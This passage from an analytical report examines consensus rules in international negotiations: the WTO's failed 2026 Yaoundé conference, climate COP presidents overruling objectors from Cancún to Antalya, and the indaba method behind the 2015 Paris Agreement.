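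Colombia, Bangladesh and India wanted any extension of the e-commerce moratorium to include renewing a moratorium on certain complaints under the WTO's intellectual-property agreement (TRIPS). Such complaints allow a government to challenge another government's policy that breaks no rule but deprives it of benefits it expected. Colombia regarded the ban on these complaints as essential for public health. USTR considered the ban harmful but says it agreed, as part of the compromise, to extend it for as long as the e-commerce moratorium. Ministers renewed neither moratorium. They also did not approve a decision to let least developed countries keep their special treatment for a time after losing that status.

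The conference did adopt three decisions. Members had already settled two in Geneva, one on small economies and one on the treatment of developing countries under product and food-safety standards. In the third, ministers agreed to keep negotiating on fisheries subsidies. Indonesia had insisted on registering its concerns about how the 2022 agreement fitted with the Law of the Sea Convention. It allowed the decision to pass after the conference circulated Indonesia's statement as an official document.

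### What Geneva has settled since

The conference chair, Cameroon's trade minister Luc Magloire Mbarga Atangana, said that ministers "ran out of time". Okonjo-Iweala told delegates shortly before midnight on Sunday that they were "very close" to a package and could finish it in Geneva, according to *MC14 Reactions* (2026), a collection of conference statements and commentary. One trade envoy, however, told the Third World Network that ministers had decided nothing and that members could choose whether to work from the drafts.

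The General Council took up the drafts on 6 and 7 May. Türkiye announced it would no longer oppose a temporary extension of the moratorium. Brazil maintained its objection, and members postponed the decisions until July, according to Geneva Watch's *MC14 Decisions Postponed to July GC Meeting* (2026). By the US count, Türkiye's shift left one member blocking agreement, down from two in Yaoundé.

McLoone's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* (2026) reports that the moratorium was still lapsed when the General Council met on 5 and 6 October, and that the Council made no decisions on it, on reform or on anything else. Almost 60 delegations spoke about reform. Several small ones complained that there were too many reform meetings for them to attend, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026). The blog's Peter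 Ungphakorn, a former WTO official, suspects that repeated calls to move from process to substance mean members have discussed a lot without getting closer. Petter Ølberg, who had led the reform talks before Yaoundé, said that month that members were stuck and frustrated, and when asked whether they were optimistic, he answered "not really", according to Trade β Blog's *WTO members regroup in struggle to revive negotiations after long hiatus* (2026).

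On 30 November Okonjo-Iweala told members that substantive negotiations had not yet resumed in any area, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026). The next ministerial conference is due in 2028. The chair of the farm talks planned a session for January 2027 on the special safeguard mechanism, the issue that prevented a deal in 2008.

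These months make lack of time a weak explanation for the failure in Yaoundé. Cameroon later raised a more specific problem with the timetable. In a September 2026 paper, reproduced in Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026), it noted that most ministers had left each of the last four conferences after about two days, before the decisions began. The officials who stay may lack the authority to make concessions that a minister could have made. Better scheduling might therefore help, but the timetable does not explain why governments have also failed to settle the same questions from their capitals.

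### Which explanation fits best?

Governments completed the Uruguay Round under the consensus rule, so the rule cannot explain the stall by itself. But it does explain why some disputes blocked agreement. India in 2014 and Brazil and Türkiye in 2026 seem to have had so little support that they would probably have lost a vote even if it required a three-quarters majority. A vote would have achieved much less in 2008, because the United States was on one side of the dispute and India and China were on the other.

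Voting would also have changed what members asked for. Governments that wanted a short moratorium might have assembled a majority and imposed one on the United States. Ravi (2026), in *India's WTO moment is now*, counts about 60 developed and large emerging economies among the members. The other 106 or so would have a comfortable simple majority, although they account for at most 10% of world trade. Unsurprisingly, then, members still broadly agree on keeping consensus, as Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) reports, while disagreeing about most other aspects of reform.

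The single undertaking explains what happened in 2008 well, but what happened at Yaoundé less well. In 2008, agreement on 18 topics could not take effect without agreement on the nineteenth. At Yaoundé, no WTO rule linked duties on downloads to the reform plan, drug patents or farm subsidies. Governments linked these issues themselves, which they could do because each could object to any decision. Abolishing the formal single undertaking would not stop a member from withholding consent to one text until it gets its way on another.

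The rise of new trading powers helps to explain why the United States and Europe could not close the Doha Round as they had closed the Uruguay Round. Ravi puts the exports of about 30 large emerging economies at $6.7 trillion in 2025, roughly a quarter of world merchandise exports. These countries are not united, however. In 2008 Brazil accepted a compromise that India refused, and in 2026 Brazil refused one that India was ready to accept. Their rise has increased the number of governments whose refusal matters, but it has not created a group that could make a deal in place of the United States and Europe.

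Keith Rockwell, a former WTO director, puts more weight on American indifference. He told Reuters that Brazil's attempt to use e-commerce to win farm concessions failed because the United States no longer felt responsible for the system. In the past, he said, the Americans "would have swallowed hard and taken a hit". They did so in 2014, when Washington gave India a promise on food stocks to save the customs agreement. Greer's claim that dozens of countries have already promised the United States not to tax its digital transmissions also supports Rockwell's view, because such promises make a WTO agreement less valuable to Washington. But the United States made some concessions in Yaoundé, including the one on TRIPS complaints, and it obviously wanted a long moratorium. It seems to care much more about particular results than about keeping the WTO going.

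The most plausible explanation is that disagreements widened as more governments became able to refuse a deal, while the United States became less willing to make concessions to reach one. The consensus rule then allowed those disagreements to stop the negotiations completely. It is hard to know how much each cause contributed, because they have operated at the same time since at least 2008.

If objectors had to give written reasons, it would be easier to tell whether a government dislikes a text or is blocking it to get something else. Researchers could also check whether the same governments reach agreement on the same subject elsewhere. Greer's digital promises suggest that the moratorium has wide support and that consensus was the obstacle, although some countries may have made them under threat of American tariffs. If India and the United States cannot agree on farm safeguards in bilateral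 talks either, a different voting rule in Geneva would probably not get them to agree.

The fisheries talks may soon provide another test of whether linking issues stalls negotiations. Their chair wants to start negotiating on a text early in 2027, and subsidies for distant-water fleets could be a major issue, according to Trade β Blog's *Chair calls for WTO fish subsidy talks to be more concrete* (2026). Because members are negotiating these rules separately from the rest of the Doha agenda, the single undertaking would not explain a failure over the subsidies themselves. But if a member accepts the fisheries text and still blocks it to win something on agriculture, that would show that members continue to link issues even after the formal rule has ended.

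## Can a climate conference chair overrule an objector?

In practice, a chair can overrule an objector. Presidents of the climate COPs have several times declared a decision adopted while a government was objecting or asking to speak, and the parties have since treated those decisions as valid. But no rule gives a president this power, and other presidents have treated an objection as final, most recently Murat Kurum, Türkiye's environment minister, in Antalya in November 2026. The uncertainty goes back to 1995, when the parties to the climate convention failed to agree on a voting rule.

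### The missing rule

The 1992 convention required the parties to adopt rules of procedure by consensus at their first conference, in Berlin in 1995. Any government that opposed voting could therefore block a voting rule.

Under rule 42 of the draft prepared by the convention's secretariat, parties were to try to reach consensus, and a two-thirds majority could decide if every effort failed. Depledge calls this unremarkable by UN standards. Negotiators had worked under the same rule when they wrote the convention, but never used it.

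Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, with Nigeria, Iran and other members of the oil producers' cartel OPEC, argued that substantive decisions should need consensus. Governments broadly agreed by then that the convention's commitments for rich countries were inadequate, and Germany and the Alliance of Small Island States had each tabled a draft protocol, or follow-up treaty, with binding emission targets. The oil exporters would probably have lost a two-thirds vote on such a protocol, so they wanted a consensus rule that might let them stop it.

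Depledge recounts that US-based lobbyists with links to fossil fuel and car companies openly passed notes to the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations during meetings, or whispered in their ears, prompting one objection after another. The Argentine diplomat Raúl Estrada Oyuela, who chaired the talks before Berlin, eventually banned anyone without a government badge from the floor.

Disagreement over money was also an obstacle. Donor countries, especially the United States and France, wanted financial decisions made by consensus. Developing countries wanted to vote on them, since they were in the majority. A compromise began to emerge that would require majorities of both donors and recipients, as in some other international bodies, but the United States and some EU countries blocked it. OPEC then proposed that a three-quarters majority should decide everything, including money. This appealed to developing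 countries but was unacceptable to donors, who would have lost every vote on finance, so it mainly made agreement less likely. The conference president, Angela Merkel, could not break the deadlock.

At the next conference, in Geneva in 1996, the Zimbabwean presidency listed options for rule 42, including a seven-eighths majority. If all of today's 198 parties voted, 67 opponents could defeat a proposal under the two-thirds option and 25 under the seven-eighths option. The parties chose neither, and at each conference they apply the draft rules, except rule 42, without having adopted them. They did this again in Belém, Brazil, in 2025, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025). Each year the president holds consultations on adopting the rules, with little expectation of progress. A separate 2011 proposal for a last-resort vote has also made no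 progress.

The parties can vote on a few things. A three-quarters majority can amend the convention or the two treaties that followed it, the 1997 Kyoto Protocol (which set emission targets for industrialised countries) and the 2015 Paris Agreement (under which every country sets its own). Under the draft rules, a simple majority can also elect officers or settle a challenge to a chair's ruling on a point of order, which is a complaint that the meeting is not following its procedure.

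Delegates avoid even these votes. In May 2012, during an argument over who should chair the talks on a new treaty, the South African ambassador Nozipho Joyce Mxakato-Diseko threatened to call a vote, but delegates settled on co-chairs instead. In Berlin in 1995, they chose Bonn as the home of the secretariat through three rounds of what was in effect a secret ballot, which eliminated Montevideo, Toronto and Geneva. Estrada insisted that this was an "informal confidential survey" and not a vote.

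### The disputes since 2009

Chairs overrode objections well before the best-known cases. In 1992, a handful of countries, mostly OPEC members along with Malaysia, waved their nameplates to protest the adoption of the UN climate convention. Some countries did the same in 1995, when the Berlin conference agreed to start the negotiations that led to the Kyoto Protocol. Both times, the chair declared the text adopted, and the objectors entered reservations.

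| Meeting | Who objected | When | What the chair did | Status of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen, 2009 | Six countries, including Bolivia, Tuvalu and Venezuela | Before any gavel | Did not declare the accord adopted | The conference took note of it |
| Cancún, 2010 | Bolivia | Before and after the gavel | Heard Bolivia, then gavelled | Decisions in force |
| Doha, 2012 | Russia, with Belarus and Ukraine | Russia asked to speak before the gavel | Gavelled without calling on Russia | Treaty amendment, binding on countries that ratify it |
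| Bonn, 2013 | Russia | At the start of the session | Let the debate run | No agenda, so one body did no work |
| Baku, 2024 | India | Just after the gavel | Let the decision stand | Decision in force |
| Belém, 2025 | Colombia, Panama, Uruguay and others | Raised flags before the gavel | Gavelled, suspended the meeting, then confirmed the decisions | Decisions in force |
| Antalya, 2026 | The EU, the UK, Norway, Panama, the Marshall Islands, Vanuatu and others | Before any gavel | Declared that there was no consensus | None |

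Many governments had hoped that the Copenhagen conference in December 2009 would produce a new treaty. Instead, a small group of leaders, including those of the United States and China, drafted a short political text called the Copenhagen Accord. When it reached the full conference, six countries declared that they opposed it. The conference only took note of the accord, after what Depledge describes as the most dramatic plenary scenes in the history of the talks. This meant that the accord was not a decision of the parties, though governments could still act on it and submit emission pledges.

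A year later, Mexico's foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, chaired the Cancún conference, where delegates badly wanted to avoid a second failure. Her team wrote two texts, one under the convention and one under the Kyoto Protocol, and offered them as a final package without square brackets. Raman's *Cancun texts adopted, overriding Bolivia's objections* reports that one came out at around noon on Friday 10 December and the other at about 5 p.m. Delegates had three hours to study them before an evening meeting, where much of the room gave Espinosa a standing ovation.

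Bolivia's ambassador, Pablo Solón, objected at that meeting, and Bolivian delegates objected again in both working groups and in the final plenaries early on Saturday. Solón said the pledges behind the texts would cut rich countries' emissions by only 13 to 17% from 1990 levels and lead to 4°C of warming. Bolivia wanted a second round of binding Kyoto targets and would not accept a voluntary system, especially one that referred to a list of national targets in a document that did not yet exist.

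Espinosa said the record would reflect Bolivia's concerns and brought down the gavel. "You cannot say there is consensus. You can only take note," Solón responded, adding that even the Danish presidency in Copenhagen had not dared to force through a decision. Espinosa replied that consensus did not mean unanimity, let alone a right of veto, and that she could not ignore the request of 193 parties.

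The Cancún decisions took effect, and one of them set up the Green Climate Fund, whose board had approved $19.3 billion for projects by late 2025. The conference also adopted a formal decision covering national pledges like those made under the Copenhagen Accord, so the six objectors of 2009 had delayed that step by only a year.

In December 2012, Abdullah bin Hamad Al-Attiyah, the Qatari president of the Doha conference, was about to put to the room an amendment that gave the Kyoto Protocol a second period of targets, running to 2020. Russia, supported by Belarus and Ukraine, clearly asked for the floor. Al-Attiyah gavelled the amendment through without letting Russia speak, whereas Espinosa had let Bolivia speak.

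The chair said afterwards that he had adopted a majority decision because more discussion would have been like "opening Pandora's box". Christiana Figueres, who headed the convention's secretariat, said that every country had clearly heard Russia's objection, but that accepting it would have meant changing the text and losing the agreement. Neither official claimed in these statements that Russia had consented. *Unanimity or standing aside?*, a study of consensus in the climate talks by Rietig, Peringer and colleagues (2023), reports both statements.

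Al-Attiyah could more safely have called a vote. The measure was an amendment to the Kyoto Protocol, which a three-quarters majority can adopt, so three countries could not have defeated it. But it would have been the first vote on substance in the history of the COPs, late in an exhausting conference. The amendment still needed ratification and did not bind a country that declined to ratify it, so being overruled harmed Russia less than it might seem.

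Russia retaliated six months later, at the June 2013 session in Bonn, by demanding a new agenda item on how the parties take decisions. The Subsidiary Body for Implementation, one of the two standing committees that prepare the COP's work, could not start without an agenda. The G77 and China, the main group of developing countries, raised a point of order and asked for the substantive work to begin. The Polish chair, Tomasz Chruszczow, ruled that the debate should continue, and when the group challenged his ruling he called for a show of hands. So many delegations abstained that Depledge suspects they did not know what to do. The ruling stood, and the committee lost the whole session to the debate.

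Later that year, in Warsaw, Russia got its item on the COP's agenda. The parties have discussed it at every conference since without reaching agreement, and in Belém they postponed it to the Antalya conference.

In November 2024 in Baku, Azerbaijan, the parties set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year in climate finance for developing countries by 2035. India's delegate objected as soon as the conference president, Mukhtar Babayev, brought down the gavel, and complained that India had asked to speak beforehand, but the decision stood. The French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, had handled Nicaragua in much the same way in Paris in 2015.

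**Belém.** The closing plenary in November 2025 was more chaotic because several countries protested about more than one text. The Brazilian president, André Corrêa do Lago, quickly gavelled through a set of indicators of how well countries are adapting to climate change. Experts and delegates had worked on indicators for two years, but the presidency had produced its own condensed list late in the second week of the conference. Panama, Uruguay and several others said that they had raised their flags before the gavel fell and that the podium had ignored them. Colombia said the same about a decision on cutting emissions, and objected to adopting it without a reference to the transition away from fossil fuels.

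Corrêa do Lago suspended the meeting for about an hour. When he came back, he said that he regretted not having known about the points of order, but that the secretariat had confirmed the decisions were adopted because he had gavelled them. He suggested that work on the disputed subjects continue in June 2026 and invited the secretariat to write up best practices. A group of Latin American countries insisted that chairs stop gavelling texts without agreement.

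Belém also produced a cover decision, the overall political text that a COP adopts alongside its technical ones. The day before the plenary, the EU and others had opposed the draft because it did not mention phasing out fossil fuels. The final version still left this out, but the EU let it pass. The EU accepted a promise to at least triple adaptation finance, which it had not been keen on, and got a fossil fuel "roadmap" that the Brazilian presidency would write on its own authority.

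**Antalya.** Türkiye and Australia shared the presidency in 2026. Kurum chaired the closing plenary, while Australia's climate minister, Chris Bowen, led the negotiations. The main product of the negotiations was a pair of cover decisions called the Antalya Pact. These contained a target for electricity to supply 35% of the world's final energy use by 2035, up from about 21%, and an ambition to capture billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide. They did not mention fossil fuels. Hindustan Times' *No deal* reports that the text instead recalled "in its entirety" the outcome of the 2023 conference in Dubai, where the parties had agreed to a transition away from fossil fuels. More than 130 countries wanted the pact to mention that transition explicitly, but Saudi Arabia and Russia resisted.

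The talks were due to end on Friday 20 November. On Sunday, Kurum presented a third draft to the plenary. According to allAfrica's *COP31 Fails to Reach Consensus On Antalya Pact*, he said that "nobody got everything they wanted" but everyone could find themselves in the text, and that consensus could also mean that. Darragh O'Brien, the Irish climate minister, then formally objected for the EU, saying it would not endorse a pact that did not mention the main cause of climate change. Slovenske novice's *Drama na podnebni konferenci* also lists Norway, Panama, the Marshall Islands and Vanuatu as opponents. ABC Color's *La Cumbre del Clima de Antalya fracasa por falta de consenso* (2026) adds the United Kingdom.

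By contrast, India, speaking for the Like-Minded Developing Countries, criticised the text for diluting rich countries' historical responsibility but said the group was still prepared to move forward, which amounted to an offer to stand aside.

Kurum did not try to gavel the pact through. "We recognise that there is no consensus on this document," he said, and declared that the decisions had not been adopted. The pact therefore has no standing, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). COP31 was the first COP since Copenhagen to fail to adopt its cover decision. Delegates still approved several technical decisions, including ones on adaptation and the Green Climate Fund. Kurum told reporters that there would be no new draft, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Kurum rules out new draft after COP31 deadlock*.

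### Who was right in Cancún?

The climate convention does not define "consensus", and Solón and Espinosa disagreed about what it means. Solón said that consensus requires the absence of any explicit rejection. Espinosa said that it gives every country the right to be heard and to have its views properly considered, and that Bolivia had been given that right. The American envoy, Todd Stern, supported her with a different argument, suggesting that the practice in the climate talks had been "general agreement rather than consensus".

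Solón had the better case on the wording. The secretariat's own guide for presiding officers quotes the two treaty definitions discussed earlier, from the Law of the Sea Convention and the WTO, and both require that no one formally objects. It also quotes a 2002 memorandum from the UN's chief lawyer. According to the memorandum, a state can dislike a decision without breaking consensus, provided that it "does not formally object to or challenge the existence of consensus". Bolivia formally objected and also challenged the existence of consensus. The memorandum also treats "consensus" and "general agreement" as interchangeable, so Stern's distinction between them does not hold.

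Espinosa was right that consensus is not unanimity, but this does little to justify overruling Bolivia. Bolivia could have stayed silent without endorsing the decision, but it objected repeatedly and gave reasons. Under the usual definition, such an objection prevents consensus. Her position also sets no obvious limit on how many objectors a chair can overrule. Depledge asks whether two or three objectors would be enough to prevent consensus if one is not, and whether it matters which countries they are.

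Past practice gives Espinosa more support. Chairs had passed over objectors in 1992 and 1995, and nobody treats the convention as void, even though some OPEC members waved their nameplates. According to a glossary from the UN's training institute, cited by Rietig and colleagues, the presiding officer may judge whether consensus exists from the "sense of the meeting". Under the draft rules, the president also announces decisions. These sources leave a chair some room for judgement when a delegation's position is unclear. Applying them to a delegation that plainly says it objects is a stretch, and Vihma (2011), in *A climate of consensus*, writes that Cancún stretched the concept further than ever before in the climate talks.

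Officials still disagree about what consensus means. Simon Stiell, head of the convention's secretariat, has said that all parties must agree on "every word, every comma, every full stop". That is closer to unanimity than to the UN lawyers' definitions, and it does not describe what happened in Baku or Belém during his tenure.

No court or committee routinely reviews a president's ruling that consensus exists. Solón announced that Bolivia would appeal to "all international bodies", but the Cancún decisions stayed in force. Vihma says the COP takes its decisions in a legal vacuum.

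An overruled objector's closest thing to a remedy is the draft rule that lets a simple majority settle a challenge to a ruling on a point of order. Bolivia would have gained nothing from it, given how little support it had in the room. When Albania tried a similar appeal in the General Assembly in 1965, only one other country voted with it. A challenge would also have had the odd result of letting a bare majority decide whether there was consensus. That comes close to the voting rule that the parties have refused to adopt since 1995.

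In practice, the decisions became valid because other governments used them. Most COP decisions impose no legal duty on the objecting country, which probably helped. Bolivia did not have to change any law because of Cancún. A WTO member overruled in the same way could face a formal dispute over obligations it had refused, so it would have much more reason to resist.

### Asking objectors to stand aside

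Rietig and colleagues, whose affiliations include a professional mediator's organisation, think chairs should neither ignore an objector nor give in at once. They want chairs to ask dissenters to stand aside, using the questions from the 2021 policy brief described earlier. Their study adds evidence of how quickly chairs now give in.

At an informal session in Bonn in June 2019, a facilitator suggested moving a stalled discussion into a smaller meeting without observers. One negotiator objected, saying only that the process belonged to the parties and that the facilitator should not overstep. The facilitator dropped the idea. Nobody asked why the negotiator opposed a smaller meeting or whether anyone else agreed. Under the proposed procedure, the facilitator would have asked for reasons, invited other views, tried to adjust the plan and then asked whether the objection was serious enough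 to overrule the rest of the room.

Chairs could adopt the proposal immediately, because nobody would have to amend the draft rules, which would itself take consensus. It would also let a government that has promised its voters to oppose something do so on the record, with dignity and without wrecking the meeting. And it might prevent some retaliation. Rietig and colleagues suggest that Russia's conduct in Bonn may have been a response to how Al-Attiyah had treated it in Doha. The timing and subject of Russia's demand make that very plausible.

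The proposal works less well against a government that sincerely objects. Rietig and colleagues say that a party should maintain a formal objection only if the decision would jeopardise the convention's purpose or the integrity of the talks. Bolivia would have said that a text leading to 4°C of warming did so. The EU said something similar about a climate pact that left out fossil fuels and, according to the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, expressly rejected the idea that reaching consensus could justify a weak outcome. Governments that sincerely object will nearly always think that they meet the standard, and others can claim to meet it even if they don't believe they do.

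The study's definition of consensus is also hard to reconcile with its argument about its best-known case, the Cancún Agreements. Its third condition for consensus is that no party formally opposes the proposal after the chair has invited it to stand aside, so the agreements would have failed if Bolivia had declined that invitation. Yet Rietig and colleagues also argue that letting them fail would have done irreparable damage and might even have ended the UN climate process. Either a president may sometimes overrule a country that refuses to stand aside, in which case someone needs to specify when, or Espinosa was wrong to adopt the agreements over Bolivia's objection.

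Whether a chair can overrule an objector hardly matters for routine business. Most objections in the climate talks are more like the one in Bonn in 2019 than the one in Cancún, and a polite question would probably be enough to resolve many of them.

### Why some objections succeed

The number of objectors matches the outcome only at the extremes. Bolivia objected alone in Cancún and failed, while at least 32 states, counting the EU's 27 members separately, successfully opposed the Antalya Pact. Between these extremes there is no clear pattern. Six countries blocked the Copenhagen Accord, but Colombia, Panama, Uruguay and several others failed to block anything in Belém. Russia had the support of two countries in Doha and failed, but in Katowice in 2018, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States alone kept the conference from welcoming a scientific report.

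Counting formal objectors can also be misleading, because it leaves out governments that are unhappy but silent. In Cancún, Norway said after the gavel that many in the audience shared Bolivia's concerns. In Antalya, the EU objected because the text left out fossil fuel language that more than 130 countries had wanted, but far fewer countries opposed the text in the final plenary.

A country's general weight doesn't explain the outcomes any better. Russia is a great power and one of the largest emitters, yet Al-Attiyah did not even let it speak. The objectors in Copenhagen included Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people. It seems to matter more whether the text would be useful without the objector. The Doha Amendment could work without Russia, since it bound only the countries that ratified it. The Antalya Pact called for a large increase in adaptation finance, and ABC Color notes that much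 of the money would have had to come from the EU. If Kurum had gavelled the pact through, some of the main payers would have just rejected it. This still does not explain Copenhagen, because the accord could have worked without Tuvalu.

Timing seems to be the best predictor of whether an objection succeeds. In these disputes, no objection raised after the gavel fell has undone a decision. In Belém, the secretariat treated the matter as closed once the gavel fell, although delegations said they had raised their flags in time. In Copenhagen and Antalya, governments stopped the texts by objecting before the gavel fell. Bolivia was the only government to object in time and still be overruled.

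The chair controls the timing, and a president who keeps reading from the papers will not see the flags. This helps explain how presidents overrule objectors, but much less about why they choose to is clear from it. A delegation that expects to be overruled can make its objection public before the plenary. Panama threatened on the Thursday to veto the Antalya text, three days before the final plenary, and the EU's opposition was public too, so Kurum could not have claimed, as Corrêa do Lago did, that he was unaware of the objections. The protests in Belém a year earlier had probably also made it riskier to gavel a text through quickly, though Kurum has not said that this influenced him.

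Delegates' support for the chair distinguishes Cancún from Copenhagen and Antalya better than any other factor. Raman describes a mood of near euphoria in Cancún. India's environment minister compared Espinosa to a goddess. Even Cuba and Ecuador, which shared several of Bolivia's criticisms, did not join it in blocking the texts. Raman works for the Third World Network, which is not hostile to Bolivia's position, so her account of the enthusiasm for Espinosa is fairly good evidence. Rietig and colleagues attribute that enthusiasm to the effort Espinosa's team put into consulting everyone beforehand.

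At Copenhagen, by contrast, most delegations had played no part in drafting the accord, and Rietig and colleagues report the criticism that the Danish prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, did not know the rules of procedure well enough. In Antalya, Kurum insisted that the presidency had listened to countries one by one and had imposed nothing. But Kate Logan of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted in Down To Earth, called the process disorganised, and few delegations seem to have been enthusiastic about the text. The African Group criticised it over adaptation money, India's group over responsibility, and the EU over fossil fuels. It is much harder for a president to overrule one country when even the governments prepared to accept the text are criticising it than when the others are applauding.

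A president does not always need strong support to overrule an objector. Parties at Belém were divided over the adaptation indicators, and the EU, Switzerland, Sierra Leone and Canada added their own complaints, but the decision survived because the president had already gavelled it through. It seems a president can overrule an objector either openly with the room's backing, as Espinosa did, or quickly and without acknowledging the objection, as happened to Russia in Doha. This reading is plausible but tentative, because there are few cases and presidents rarely explain themselves frankly.

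Kurum said that the decision rested with the parties and that the presidency could not impose an agreement on them, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 ends without consensus as EU, Panama reject final draft*. He also blamed countries that had "fixated on a word or a phrase". Most governments agree that the rules limit the presidency in this way, and that reading is convenient for a host whose conference has just failed. Espinosa worked under the same draft rules and did not think they prevented her from overruling an objector.

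Ethiopia will host the next conference, in Addis Ababa in 2027. Its president may benefit from Antalya as Espinosa benefited from the failure in Copenhagen. Delegates in Cancún told Raman privately that the talks might not recover from another failure, which is why many developing countries accepted texts they had doubts about. But Espinosa had to overrule only Bolivia. Saudi Arabia or Russia may well object to a text that names fossil fuels clearly enough to satisfy the EU, and Russia has already made the talks lose a session after a president ignored its objection.

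## How did the Paris conference reach agreement in 2015?

Almost no government still objected when Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister, declared the Paris Agreement adopted on 12 December 2015. IISD's *Summary report, 29 November* (2015) credits the French presidency with a "procedural revolution", based partly on a kind of meeting called an indaba. Governments had also removed some of the hardest disputes before the conference opened.

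### The indaba

Among the Zulu and Xhosa peoples of South Africa, an indaba is a gathering that a chief calls to settle an important matter. DNA India (2015), drawing on the South African delegate Brian Mantlana, describes it as open to everyone, though only the principal elders and headmen sit at the table and decide. A climate conference can also be open to all 196 parties, but no small group can decide for them.

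South Africa brought the indaba into the climate talks when it hosted the Durban conference in 2011. AFP reported at the time that the indaba was one of several African traditions the hosts were using to ease negotiations that had been deadlocked for years. The talks deadlocked again in their last minutes. According to IAF, an association of professional facilitators, the presidency prevented a collapse by asking representatives of the main countries to meet and speak directly to each other. The conference then agreed to start negotiations on "a protocol, another legal instrument or an agreed outcome with legal force" and to finish them by 2015. A government could accept that mandate without deciding which of the three it wanted.

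The Durban huddle was an emergency measure for a few countries, but by 2015 the indaba had become a regular type of session. Delegates told the others their hard limits but also had to suggest a solution, as Quartz's *This simple negotiation tactic brought 195 countries to consensus* explains. In an ordinary session, a delegate who shows flexibility risks making a concession and getting nothing in return, so it is safer to repeat the opening position. If everyone has to offer something, flexibility is less risky and the chair learns which wording countries might accept, although delegates can still exaggerate their limits.

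### Two weeks in Paris

French leaders visited more than 140 countries before the conference, according to *How the world solved the ‘shall’ crisis* (Friedman, 2015). France also held preparatory meetings for ministers. Norway's chief negotiator, Aslak Brun, recalls in *Conference Diplomacy* (2016) that ministers at these meetings could make only short general remarks before they went into small groups and answered pointed questions they had not seen in advance.

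More than 150 heads of state and government gave speeches on 30 November, the first full day, and left the drafting to others. In Copenhagen six years earlier, leaders had arrived near the end and negotiated the text themselves.

Officials spent the first week in groups, each working on a few articles. On Friday they chose to continue from a version that included compromise wording by the groups' facilitators, but they made little progress. The draft they handed over on 5 December had the article on the agreement's purpose entirely in square brackets, with more brackets inside. Chiew and Raman called it "far from consensus" in *Smooth transmission of text for agreement*.

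Fabius then took over and chaired a new committee, the Comité de Paris. It was open to every party, and delegates could also follow it on screens around the site. The committee worked on the principle that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed, much like a WTO single undertaking.

Fabius sent the difficult subjects to indabas led by ministers, most of them in pairs from a richer and a poorer country. Gabon and Germany led the talks on finance and other support, Brazil and Singapore those on the division of duties between developed and developing countries, and the Gambia and the United Kingdom those on long-term goals. Some of the later appointments look shrewd, because ministers who are responsible for part of a text presumably find it harder to denounce the whole. Fabius gave the preamble to Claudia Salerno of Venezuela, and adaptation to René Orellana of Bolivia and a Swedish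 minister. Venezuela and Bolivia had opposed the Copenhagen Accord, and at the Copenhagen conference Salerno had banged her hand bloody trying to get the chair's attention.

The indabas narrowed some disputes, but on 9 December Singapore's minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, reported that parties were "not yet ready to place their final positions on the table". At 3 p.m. that day Fabius presented a revised draft and closed the session at once so that delegations could read it. IISD's *Daily report for 9 December 2015* records that they returned at 8 p.m. to give their first reactions. Many had complaints, but they accepted the draft as a basis for negotiation. Fabius then led an overnight indaba on finance, ambition and the division of duties, while a parallel meeting dealt with the other unresolved questions.

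He issued the next draft at 9 p.m. on Thursday 10 December. BusinessEurope's *One looooong indaba away from the final agreement…* (2015) says that the number of square brackets had fallen from 300 to 50. Inquirer's *‘Indaba of Solutions’ key to climate agreement at COP21* gives the earlier figure as 367, and EnviroNews' *Analytics of second draft Paris outcome* counts 48 in the new draft, plus 13 places where parties still had to choose between options. On any of these counts, more than four fifths of the brackets had gone in a day. The drop exaggerates the progress, because a bracket around a minor phrase counts as much as one around climate finance, which was still unresolved. Parties could also still dispute wording outside the brackets.

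At 11.30 that night Fabius opened an "indaba of solutions", in which delegates were supposed to offer compromises instead of making more statements. When two sides could not agree, the chair sent them away to look for a solution and report back within 30 to 45 minutes, according to IISD (2015). Manuel Pulgar-Vidal, the Peruvian minister who had presided over the previous COP, chaired another meeting at the same time.

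Fabius spent Friday consulting privately with parties and groups, and on Saturday he presented a final text as a package. IISD attributes much of his success to the fact that he never produced a surprise text of his own, though delegates had long suspected that the French had one ready. Without one, ministers had to sort through the options themselves, and nobody had the "easy out" of rejecting the president's text. IISD's explanation is right about the earlier drafts but a little generous about the last one. The presidency had to settle whatever was still open on Friday, and delegations had only an afternoon to study the result, although they recognised most of it.

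### How open was it?

The French presidency had a reputation for transparency, but Brun's account shows that the real bargaining was often private. Norway and Saint Lucia brokered agreement on the temperature goal and the rules for strengthening pledges over time in several late-night sessions. Only the most interested parties attended, and observers were excluded. Brun argues that it is easier to build consensus among a few representative countries first and then report to everyone, and the WTO defends its green rooms in almost the same words. Paris seems to have caused less resentment because parties could see each new draft and comment on it in the full committee.

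Fabius also took sides as chair. When Norway and Saint Lucia told him that a consensus text on temperature would have to leave out the most ambitious option, he strongly advised them to keep it in. French diplomats then lobbied the strongest opponents, including three members of the G20 group of large economies. The United States and other rich countries eventually accepted 1.5°C as an aspiration. In exchange, the conference decision stated that the article on climate damage created no liability or right to compensation. A facilitator who only looked for a midpoint between the countries' positions would have produced a weaker text.

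The High Ambition Coalition, an informal alliance led by the Marshall Islands, also helped France. Thirteen parties had attended one of its ministerial meetings in Berlin that May. The United States appeared with it publicly two days before the Paris conference ended, Brazil joined the next day, and over 100 countries eventually supported its demands. The presidency chose ministers from the coalition's core group to broker the issues it cared about most. Brun's account is approving, and he worked for one of the coalition's founders, so he may overrate its influence. But IISD also reports the view that the coalition marginalised countries outside it.

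### "Shall" and "should"

The presidency released the final text at about 1.30 p.m. on Saturday. Under its Article 4.4, developed countries "shall continue taking the lead" by adopting economy-wide targets for cutting emissions, while developing countries "should continue enhancing" their efforts. In a treaty, "shall" normally creates a legal duty and "should" does not.

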